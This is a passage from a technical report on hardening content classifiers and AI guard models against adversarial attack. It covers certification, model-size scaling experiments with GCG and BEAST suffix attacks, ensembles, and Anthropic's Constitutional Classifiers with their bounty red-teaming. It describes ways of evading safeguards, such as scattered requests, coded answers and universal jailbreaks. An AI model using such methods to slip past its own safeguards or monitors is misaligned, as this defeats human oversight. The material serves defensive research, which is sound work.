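These tests cannot rule out attacks that nobody tried, but a certified defence can rule out some of them. It comes with a proof that no change of a stated kind and size will alter the classifier's decision on a particular input.

For a linear classifier, the proof is short. With 100 features and a weight of 0.1 on each, changing every feature by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the score by at most $10\varepsilon$. If an input scores 0.3 above the threshold, no change smaller than 0.03 per feature can lower its score to the threshold.

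Neural networks usually need a statistical method. The classifier votes on many randomly altered copies of the input, and the size of the majority determines how much change the decision can withstand. Suppose each copy of a 20-word post keeps five random words and hides the rest, and the classifier labels 80% of the copies harmful. An attacker who replaces one word affects only the 25% of copies that contain it. Even if all of those became harmless votes, 55% would still be harmful, so the decision would stand. Replacing two words affects about 45% of the copies, which could reduce the harmful share to 35%, and the proof no longer holds. (In practice, the developer samples the copies and uses a cautious estimate of the 80%.)

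The guarantee in this example holds whichever word the attacker picks, so it withstands Chai and colleagues' objection that such methods treat all words alike while attackers choose the most influential ones. The proof's limited coverage is a more serious problem. Someone who rewords a 20-word post will usually change more than two words, and often the post's length and word order. To certify a classifier against all rewording, a developer would need a precise definition of which texts have the same meaning, and nobody has one. A fixed list of synonyms is precise enough for a proof but leaves out new slang, metaphor and allusion.

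A certificate also doesn't show that a decision is correct. A classifier that passed every post would never change its decision, so even its wrong decisions could be certified.

Fraud detectors are better suited to certification because a bank can describe many of the possible changes to a payment. Researchers have used an exact solver to obtain proofs of this kind for tree models in network security. But a proof covers only changes within the limits it assumes, so a certificate for small changes to a €900 purchase would not cover a fraudster who gets past the detector by buying a €500 phone instead.

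## Whether a larger model is harder to fool

A developer can use a larger classifier instead of training one on attacks, or do both. Larger language models usually understand slang, allusion and odd spelling better, but EvoHarmBench's comparison of leading and small models couldn't isolate the effect of size. To do that, researchers need to use the same attack method on models of many sizes that share a design and training data.

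### An experiment across sizes

Howe and colleagues, whose spam filters appeared in the first section, ran such a comparison, mostly with Pythia, a set of research models with similar designs trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. As classifiers, these models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also used Qwen2.5, a more capable family from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

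They trained the Pythia models on six tasks: deciding whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. The Qwen2.5 models did only the first four. Even without an attack, no model reached 75% accuracy on helpfulness or harmlessness.

All three attacks add text to the end of the input. RandomToken tries strings of ten random tokens until one works or the budget runs out. GCG has full access to the model and uses the gradient to improve its ten tokens step by step. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates, and needs only the model's outputs.

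The attack success rate here counts both spam that got through and ordinary emails that the attack made the classifier label as spam.

### Size without training on attacks

Before adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

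Part of the inconsistency is due to chance. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier version of the project in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*. They built classifiers from several snapshots of each Pythia model, saved during the last 3% of its original training. Classifiers of the same size varied widely in how well they withstood attack. The choice of snapshot or random starting point could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times larger. Their explanation is that training can settle on many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which withstand attack. If so, a developer learns very little about the effect of size by testing one small classifier against one large one.

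Howe and colleagues found one steady trend when they attacked Qwen2.5 chat models to make them answer harmful requests. Each larger model refused more reliably than the one before. They attribute this to the safety training the models had already received, though they did not test the explanation by removing that training.

Earlier evidence on whether larger models are harder to fool is mixed. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites a 2022 study in which chatbots trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no trend. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) notes that tests on HarmBench showed no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Size also makes some weaknesses worse, including, according to Canale's literature review, susceptibility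 to poisoned training data. This matters for any classifier that retrains on what users submit.

### What more attack compute buys

The trends were much cleaner from the attacker's side. Success rose smoothly with the computing spent on the attack, for both families and all three attacks. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line on logarithmic scales. If $p$ is the success rate, $\kappa$ the compute and $c$ and $a$ constants for a particular model and attack, then

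$$\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,\kappa^{a}.$$

Suppose $a$ is 1 and an attack succeeds on 2% of inputs. Ten times as much compute would raise the success rate to 17%, and a hundred times as much would raise it to 67%. An operator can therefore test attacks with several amounts of compute and roughly estimate the success rate for an attacker who has more.

A smaller $a$ means that extra compute helps the attacker less. Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, although on spam, BEAST gained more from extra compute against larger Pythia models. GCG needed more steps to fool larger Pythia models, but about the same number for every size of Qwen2.5.

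Attacking a larger model always takes more compute, because every step of the attack has to run the model. An attacker who runs a copy of the classifier has to supply that extra compute. When an attacker tests posts on a live platform instead, the platform supplies the compute, and the attacker uses up accounts and time.

### Fewer examples, more compute

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 examples with GCG and trained the classifier on a mix of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. They increased the training attack from 8 steps in the first round to 64 in the last. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, even against a stronger, 128-step version of the attack. More rounds reduced the rate to below 5% for models of every size.

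Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in Google's tests on Magika. This may be because the attack was confined to ten tokens at the end of a text, which the classifier can learn to discount without losing anything useful. The researchers also attacked texts from both classes, so a spam filter couldn't just learn that strange endings mean spam.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round cost more, and the total compute was higher. Canale put numbers on this by reanalysing the published data for Pythia classifiers of up to 2.6 billion parameters, with a method registered in advance. He measured the compute needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy, and fitted it to a power of the model's size $N$:

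$$\text{compute} \propto N^{\alpha}.$$

| Task | Exponent $\alpha$ (95% interval) | Compute needed by a model ten times larger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 4.0 times as much |
| Film reviews | 0.35 (0.15–0.54) | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 (0.24–0.55) | 2.5 times |
| Word length | 0.49 (0.19–0.78) | 3.1 times |

On spam, the larger model would also need about 62% fewer training examples. Canale sums up the spam result as "scaling helps" because hardening took about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. In absolute terms, the largest model still needed roughly 33 times as much compute as the smallest.

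The exponents are probably too low. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds, with the attack strengthening slowly, and the largest for only five, so that every size used a similar amount of compute. Canale thinks this may have inflated the compute figures for small models. Only the four smallest sizes had the same number of rounds. The spam exponent for those four is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it.

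### Attacks that the training didn't cover

Larger models had some advantage when the test attack differed from the training attack, but it depended on how the attack differed.

| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG at the end of the text | BEAST at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG at the end | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
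| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No size was reliably protected |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Small models gained more: success against them fell from above 95% to below 75% |

Moving the same kind of attack from the end of a text to the beginning is a trivial change for an attacker, and it defeated models of every size. A classifier that has learned to distrust the last ten tokens would fail in just this way. Howe and colleagues suggest that generalisation to new attacks also improves with size and that still larger models might cope. That is possible, but no model in the experiment did. (They ran the test at the start of the text only once because it was expensive.)

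The last row reverses an earlier result. In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that only the larger models gained protection against GCG from training on random tokens. That test used ten steps of GCG and the later one used 128, which may explain the difference. In any case, Canale found that training on random tokens did not bring GCG's success rate down to 10% at any model size, however long the training went on.

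### Who gains when both sides spend more

Both sides can buy more compute, so Howe and colleagues plotted one side's spending against the other's. The horizontal axis shows the compute $D$ that the defender has spent on adversarial training. The vertical axis shows the compute $A$ that an attacker then needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. Both scales are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means

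$$A = k\,D^{s}.$$

Every slope in the experiment was below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. With a slope of 1, neither side would gain, because doubling the defender's compute would also double the compute needed for an attack. If the slope were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the compute needed for a 2% success rate by only 1.41, and an attacker who had also doubled their compute would succeed more often. The defender would need four times as much compute to offset each doubling by the attacker. The slopes were lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training.

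The height of the line, set by $k$, depends on model size. On spam, larger Pythia models had higher lines, so attackers needed more compute against the same amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at every size they studied, but that if the lines keep rising as models grow, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending.

The two axes also measure different things, because the defender uses compute once to protect against attacks on every input, while the attacker must use it again for each input unless the same text works on many. The slope therefore greatly understates the difficulty for a spammer with a million messages, but not for someone who needs only one answer about a weapon.

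### How far to trust the extrapolation

The forecast that defenders will eventually win holds only if they keep making their models larger. At any fixed model size, a slope below 1 means that the defender's position worsens whenever both sides increase their spending at the same rate. A chatbot's developer may well replace its guard model with a larger one every year, but a platform that classifies every post can't do that for long.

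Classifiers of up to 12 billion parameters are small beside leading language models, but most guard models, including the Qwen3Guard family, are in that range. The researchers observed that the attacker has the advantage at these sizes. The forecast would matter only for much larger classifiers.

The lines may also stop rising. Howe and colleagues found that larger models kept any advantage they had before adversarial training but did not extend it. On a task like word length, where size gave no advantage beforehand, there is less reason to expect the lines to rise. The different sizes of Qwen2.5 also ended up closer together than those of Pythia. Canale found signs that the resources needed to harden a spam filter increase faster among larger models, though this could be chance (p = 0.06).

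Every attack in the experiment added tokens to an otherwise unchanged text, so the results don't show whether size helps against people who reword a post or use metaphor. Larger models might have a bigger advantage there, because classifying such posts depends mostly on understanding them. The training method was also inefficient. Howe and colleagues point out that making small changes to a model's internal representations finds adversarial examples with less compute than GCG, and training that way could change the slopes in the defender's favour.

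According to Howe and colleagues, studies of image classifiers between 2019 and 2023 found that deeper networks, wider networks and more unlabelled training images all improved robustness. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 fitted scaling laws to the compute spent on adversarial training, and both concluded that scale alone would not solve the robustness problem.

### Capability and resistance to jailbreaks

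The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak link between capability and robustness in the largest commercial models. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks against them succeeded. It reports an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in GPQA scores account for about a tenth of the variation in attack success.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest, held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The organisers then ran a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. According to the paper, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. The models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness.

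An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the comparison covers those 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.67, so a fairly strong link remains possible. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, which is also inconclusive (p = 0.12).

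The argument that effort spent on safeguards matters more than capability rests more on the size of the differences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker describes a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, but one leading system took 40 times as long to break as another, which he attributes to targeted investment in safeguards. FAR.AI's leaderboard fits this view, since two of the four leading models it compared in 2026 broke easily.

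These studies tested language models and agents rather than classifiers. AISI concludes that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can interpret languages or codes that its monitor can't. This applies directly to guards, so a guard may need to be scaled up along with the model it protects, even if the guard's own test results haven't changed.

### Guard models of different sizes

In published comparisons, larger guard models are little better than smaller ones and sometimes worse. In Young's tests, the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma was 62.4% accurate and the 9-billion version 54.7%. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion. Young suggests that safety classification may not benefit from extra capacity the way general language tasks do.

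The figures can't support that conclusion. About 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would have scored 64.7% and beaten all four. The test didn't hold false positive rates equal, so the smaller guards may simply flag more prompts.

Training seems to matter more than size in two developers' own tests from 2026. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a guard with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 84.8 across seven safety benchmarks, compared with 72.8 for Llama Guard 3, which is 13 times larger. Size made little difference within the Qwen3Guard family, whose strict mode averaged 81.3 at 0.6 billion parameters and 83.4 at 4 billion. The guards in *UniGuard* (2026) were trained to handle kinds of input they hadn't seen before, and the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters were only marginally better than the one with 0.6 billion.

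Both comparisons show that a small guard can classify ordinary test prompts about as well as a larger one, but neither used an attack adapted to each guard. The small Pythia spam filters also performed about as well as the larger ones when not under attack.

### When to pay for size and when for training

Adversarial training is usually a better first step than using a larger model. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate by more than 70 percentage points. The largest drop from increasing model size alone was similar, and it came on film reviews with a model about 1,500 times larger.

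The extra compute for hardening a large classifier is rarely a good reason to choose a small one. Suppose a platform runs a 2.6-billion-parameter classifier on 100 million posts a day, each 100 tokens long. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a day's traffic takes $5.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The hardening in Canale's analysis would take 0.03% of the original training compute, or about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which is as much as the classifier uses on 40 minutes of traffic. Even if hardening against reworded posts took a hundred times more, it would use less compute than three days' traffic. The compute for running the model matters more, because a classifier ten times larger uses about ten times as much on every post.

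So a larger model is easiest to justify where traffic is light or each miss is very harmful, as with a guard against weapons requests. It also makes sense when attack examples are scarce. If people have to write and label each example, as they did for Redwood's injury filter, needing 62% fewer of them could save more than the larger model costs. The saving is small when software can generate and label attacks by the thousand.

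An operator can look at the posts a classifier misses to see which kind of problem the classifier has. If it catches the plain version of a post but misses the version with misspellings or padding, training on such changes will probably help. If it can't interpret a cipher or an allusion that the intended reader understands, more examples may teach it only those particular ones, and a larger model is more likely to help.

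Before paying for a larger model, the developer could train several copies of the current classifier from different random starting points and keep the one that best resists attack. The variation that Howe and colleagues found between models of the same size suggests that this could improve robustness as much as doubling the model's size, at no extra running cost. The developer would then need to test the chosen copy on new attacks, because the best of several results on one test is partly luck.

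## Combining several classifiers

An operator can run several classifiers together as an ensemble instead of choosing the most robust one. How much this helps depends on how the operator combines their decisions and how often the classifiers make the same mistakes.

### Four ways to combine decisions

If the operator blocks an input whenever any classifier flags it, an attacker has to get past all of them, but legitimate users are subject to every classifier's false alarms. Blocking only when all the classifiers agree removes most false alarms, but the attacker has to fool just one. The operator can also average the classifiers' scores and compare the result with a single threshold.

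In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens all traffic and forwards suspicious inputs to a more expensive one. The cascade blocks an input only if both classifiers flag it, so the operator sets the first threshold low enough to forward nearly everything harmful. Suppose the first classifier forwards 98% of harmful inputs and 10% of all traffic, and the second catches 90% of the harmful inputs it receives. The cascade then catches 88% of harmful inputs, compared with 90% if the second classifier screened all traffic. If the first classifier costs a third as much per input as the second, the cascade costs 43% as much as running the second on all traffic. However, an input that fools the first classifier never reaches the second, which is the better of the two.

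### Why shared errors matter

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful inputs. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. But classifiers with similar designs and training data tend to miss the same inputs. If each misses a share $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful inputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of those inputs. This means 55% of the harmful inputs that get past one classifier also get past the other. An operator can measure this share directly by submitting every successful attack on one classifier to the other.

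The table adds a false positive rate of 0.1% for each classifier and is based on the assumption that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses.

| Rule | Misses, if independent | Misses, at correlation 0.5 | False positive rate, if independent | False positive rate, at correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One classifier alone | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Block if either flags | 1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
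| Block only if both flag | 19% | 14.5% | 0.0001% | 0.05% |

A fair comparison between one classifier and a combination has to hold the false positive rate constant. The payment network's classifier in the section on error budgets missed 20% of fraud at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the network used two such classifiers and blocked any payment that either flagged, it would have to raise both thresholds until each wrongly flagged about 0.05% of legitimate payments. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the pair would miss about 7% of fraud if their errors were independent, but 16% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

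Averaging does better on ordinary traffic because it uses each classifier's score for the payment, not only whether that score crossed a threshold. Two classifiers with independent scores would together miss only 0.7% of the fraud at the same false positive rate.

However, an attacker can exploit averaging by fooling one member so strongly that it dominates the result, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) point out in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Suppose three classifiers each score a post 2 points above the threshold. If the attacker lowers one score by 7 points, the average falls below the threshold, even though the other two scores are still above it. A rule that blocks a post when any classifier flags it would still block this one.

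Correlations measured on ordinary traffic are also a poor guide to how the combination will perform against an attacker who targets it as a whole. If 1% of harmful inputs get past both classifiers, the attacker searches specifically for one of those inputs.

### Weak defences in combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combined defences for image classifiers, with full knowledge of how each worked.

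One defence ran a classifier on an image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed, and flagged the image if the results differed too much. It had a reported accuracy of 99.74% in detecting attacks that were not designed to evade it, but attacks that were designed to evade it succeeded on every image. On handwritten digits, these attacks had to make changes 23% larger than those needed to defeat colour reduction alone. On photographs, they needed smaller changes than attacks on colour reduction alone, probably because the search for those attacks had not found the smallest changes that would work. Another defence combined a general classifier with classifiers specialised in commonly confused classes, and attacks designed to evade it also succeeded every time.

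He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and flagged an image if any detector did. The average change needed to fool the system rose about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18 on their measure of distance, but was still imperceptible. The next table shows how often an attack built against one detector also fooled each of the others.

| Attack built against | Fooled the detector that reads images | Fooled the detector that reads inner layers | Fooled the detector that looks for unusual final-layer values |
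| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The detector that reads images | | 43% | 96% |
| The detector that reads inner layers | 51% | | 92% |
| The detector that looks for unusual final-layer values | 21% | 18% | |

He et al. suggest that this transfer explains why the combination added so little. That can't be the whole explanation, since only about half the attacks transferred between the two detectors that were harder to fool. An attacker who searches for inputs that fool all three detectors at once doesn't need attacks on one to transfer to another. A low transfer rate is therefore a good sign, but testing the combination still requires attacking it directly.

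Philippon and Gagné (2023) wrote in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensembles were still vulnerable to adaptive attacks. A year later, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a more elaborate ensemble inside a single network. It processes noisy copies of an image at four resolutions and collects predictions from many of the network's layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones correct. To stop one layer from dominating, it rescales the predictions and uses a middle or high-ranking score for each class instead of the average. They reported that, without adversarial training, the ensemble reached 72% accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

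Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the published code. The models' accuracy was 62% and 48% under standard attacks, but 11% and 14% under attacks adapted to the defence. The defence's noise and unusual combination rule had obfuscated the gradients. The researchers got around this by attacking a version that used a plain average, transferring the resulting adversarial examples to the real defence, and averaging over many random draws.

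Zhang and colleagues' first version had reported accuracy near zero because of a bug. Each stage of the attack measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 20 times the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error and gave a preliminary accuracy above 20% for a stronger version of the defence on CIFAR-100. That is still less than half of the 48% first reported. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program, which seems a sensible precaution for any robustness test.

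Fort also argues that some successful attacks changed what the pictures looked like to people. When a lecture audience chose from a short list of classes, most people classified an altered picture of a house as a road, as the model had. If this is common, the test counts some reasonable answers as errors, but Fort demonstrated it with only two pictures.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

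Anthropic combines classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which blocked an exchange if either of two classifiers flagged it. One assessed the user's request, and the other scored the model's answer after each token, without access to the request.

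The training data came from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model trained only to be helpful wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these, applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and used a model to generate further attacks. They also added harmless requests and answers to limit false alarms.

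Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype language model protected by classifiers, offering rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused far too many legitimate requests for everyday use. A more practical version, tested with automated attacks rather than by these participants, blocked over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the language model alone. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of real traffic than the unprotected model and required 23.7% more computation.

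### The January 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers later found two general weaknesses in the design. They could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, or get the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request. Such attacks often make the model's answers worse. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, though other attacks might reduce it less.

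Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it. A coded answer is much easier to recognise alongside the request that set up the code. Running this larger classifier on every answer used 50% more compute than the old system.

In a cascade, a first-stage classifier about a third the size of the second screened all traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but only partly because of the cascade, since updating the second-stage classifier alone gave a threefold reduction.

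The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computing, so the researchers replaced it with a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations and takes almost no extra computing. During training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't make an answer look harmful. They gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. Because each training label applies to a whole exchange, without this weighting the probe would learn to give high scores to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

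The final system is a cascade in which the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier. The system then takes a weighted average of their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report a further eightfold reduction in compute, which comes from removing 77% of the compute and nearly halving the traffic to the second stage.

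One study compared pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, setting every threshold to give the same refusal rate on a public collection of chatbot conversations. A probe combined with a small text classifier had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Pairing the text classifier with a second, smaller one helped much less, even though it used more compute.

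This is probably because the probe and the text classifier share fewer errors. Their scores on the attacks were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. The probe may also catch disguised requests that a small text classifier can't decode, because it reads the activations of the model that has to understand the request. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

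### How much more robust is it?

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack four successive systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a break if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts, assuming independent attempts.

| System | Breaks | Attempts | Breaks per thousand (95% interval) | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
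| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

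The fall in cost from 100% to 3.5% is large and doesn't depend on rare events. If the old system still added 23.7% to the cost of running the language model, the new one would add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is much less certain. The newest system's rate is based on a single break, and its interval includes the oldest system's rate. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of their 14 combined breaks. Attempts by the same person are also not independent, so the true intervals are probably wider.

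The final system did not clearly take longer to break than the two-classifier cascade. Its one break took 30 hours, according to the person who found it, while breaks of the cascade took 33 hours on average.

The test conditions also changed between systems. The oldest classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the newest protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions and no longer deducted attempts from a limited credit. Better guidance should have made breaks easier to find, but unlimited free attempts could have lowered the number of breaks per thousand attempts even if the classifiers had not improved.

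When comparing pairs of classifiers, the researchers chose each pair's weights to minimise attack success on the test set, which makes every pair look better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the pair that combines the probe with the text classifier, since equal weights worked nearly as well. A bigger limitation is that the researchers fixed the attacks in advance, so none was adapted to that pair.

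Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. At 0.05%, a service with ten million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them, nearly all harmless if dangerous requests are as rare as in the section on error budgets.

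All the authors work at Anthropic. They thank outside organisations, including the UK and US government AI institutes, for attacking versions of the system, but don't report those results separately. They acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks in the two-classifier cascade, where bounty participants had found none. Finding no universal jailbreaks in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that none exist. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

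### Evidence the attacker doesn't write

The probe and the text classifier process the same exchange, so an attacker might still find wording that fools both. A classifier that uses evidence other than the text can be harder to fool, because changing the wording doesn't affect it. The models in FraudBench's ensemble, by contrast, all used the same features, and on one dataset the ensemble did no better than chance under attack.

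Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared account features with text features on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of which were bots. One classifier used 24 features of the account, such as its age, its followers and how much of its profile the owner had filled in. Another used 12 features of the text in the profile and one post. The account classifier scored a random bot above a random person 97.7% of the time. The text classifier did so 83.0% of the time, and a classifier with both sets of features did so 98.1% of the time.

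Katyal then changed the bots' posts to match people's typical use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. On the accounts set aside for this test, the text classifier's figure fell from 84.2% to 78.5%. When Katyal replaced the text features with values drawn from human accounts, it fell to 46.6%, slightly worse than chance. The account classifier stayed at 98.1% in both tests because neither changed any account's history.

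Adding text features to account history reduced false alarms from 14 to 9 among 416 people and missed bots from 37 to 32 among 314. Under the harsher attack, the combined classifier's figure fell from 98.4% to 97.8%, slightly below the account classifier's. An operator can therefore keep the text features with little loss of performance, provided the classifier doesn't depend on them.

Attackers can fake account history by buying old accounts or letting new ones age before using them, and Katyal tested neither tactic. The data dates from 2017 and 2018, when 46% of the people in the sample had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. Since late 2022, users of the platform, now called X, have been able to pay for verification, so the badge is probably a much weaker signal. Katyal also altered posts with simple rules instead of a language model.

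False alarms are most likely to affect new users. Human accounts in the sample were 6.6 years old on average and bots 3.9, so a classifier that relies heavily on account age will tend to flag someone who joined last week as a bot.

### Misleading an attack detector

Some operators might add a detector for text that someone has altered to fool the main classifier. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a platform where the classifier rejects harmful posts, the detector checks those that pass, and a human moderator reviews any post the detector flags. The attacker adds words that trigger the detector while the classifier's decision stays correct. The moderator then keeps getting alarms that seem needless, and the platform may eventually switch the detector off.

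An attacker could waste moderators' time with harmless posts and run little risk of a ban, because the posts don't have to break any rules.

Rusert tested three detectors on news articles and film reviews. The detectors' accuracy fell by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and dataset, while the main classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or improved. Three people who saw both models' decisions also judged whether an attack was taking place. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 41% of the misleading texts, 67% of texts altered to fool the classifier and 87% of unaltered ones.

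The detector flagged texts that someone had altered, but Rusert counts these alarms as false because the classifier still labeled the texts correctly. That is a reasonable standard if the detector's job is to find the classifier's mistakes. The study doesn't show how long moderators would take to lose trust in a real detector. The attack also needs the scores from both models, which few platforms would reveal.

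Training one detector on these attacks raised its accuracy on new ones only slightly, from between 3% and 11%, depending on the classifier it protected, to between 12% and 16%. A simpler defence, which uses the main classifier's confidence to decide whether to accept an alarm, worked much better. For one detector on news articles, it raised accuracy on the misleading texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of ordinary attacks detected fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

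The confidence check works because attacks on the main classifier usually leave it with low confidence in its decision. An attacker who kept changing a post until the classifier gave the wrong label with high confidence might evade both the classifier and the detector, but Rusert did not test this.

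## Running the classifier and repairing it after a break

Tests before launch measure a classifier against the traffic and attacks its developer knows about, but both change once it is in service. The operator has to notice new misses, most of which nobody reports, and repair the classifier without causing many false alarms.

### Checking what got through

An operator who reviews only flagged inputs learns the classifier's precision but not its catch rate, which also depends on the harmful inputs it missed. User reports reveal some of these, but relying on the reports can make a failing classifier look better than it is.

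Suppose a platform receives 10,000 harmful posts a day. Its staff estimate the classifier's catch rate by dividing the number of harmful posts it caught by the total number they know about. Spammers then adopt a coded vocabulary that most users don't recognise and the intended readers don't want to report.

| | Before the new code | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful posts caught | 6,000 | 3,000 |
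| Missed, but reported by users | 1,000 | 350 |
| Missed and never reported | 3,000 | 6,650 |
| Catch rate as measured | 86% | 90% |
| True catch rate | 60% | 30% |

The measured rate rises by about four points while the true rate halves. If the platform retrains the classifier on the posts it knows about, the new version will learn little about the code that is defeating it.

People therefore have to review a random sample of unflagged traffic, as Raff and colleagues recommended. When harm is rare, reviewers can find more misses per hour by dividing unflagged posts into bands by score and sampling the higher bands more heavily. If band $b$ contains $N_b$ posts and reviewers find $k_b$ harmful ones among the $n_b$ they check, then

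$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_b N_b\,\frac{k_b}{n_b}.$$

Suppose 100,000 posts score just below the threshold and 9.9 million score well below it. Reviewers check 1,000 from each band and find 20 harmful posts in the upper band and none in the lower. The upper band contains about 2,000 harmful posts. By the rule of three, the lower band could still contain almost 30,000. To lower that limit to 1,000, reviewers would have to check 29,700 posts from the lower band and find nothing harmful. At 30 seconds a post, that would take about 250 hours.

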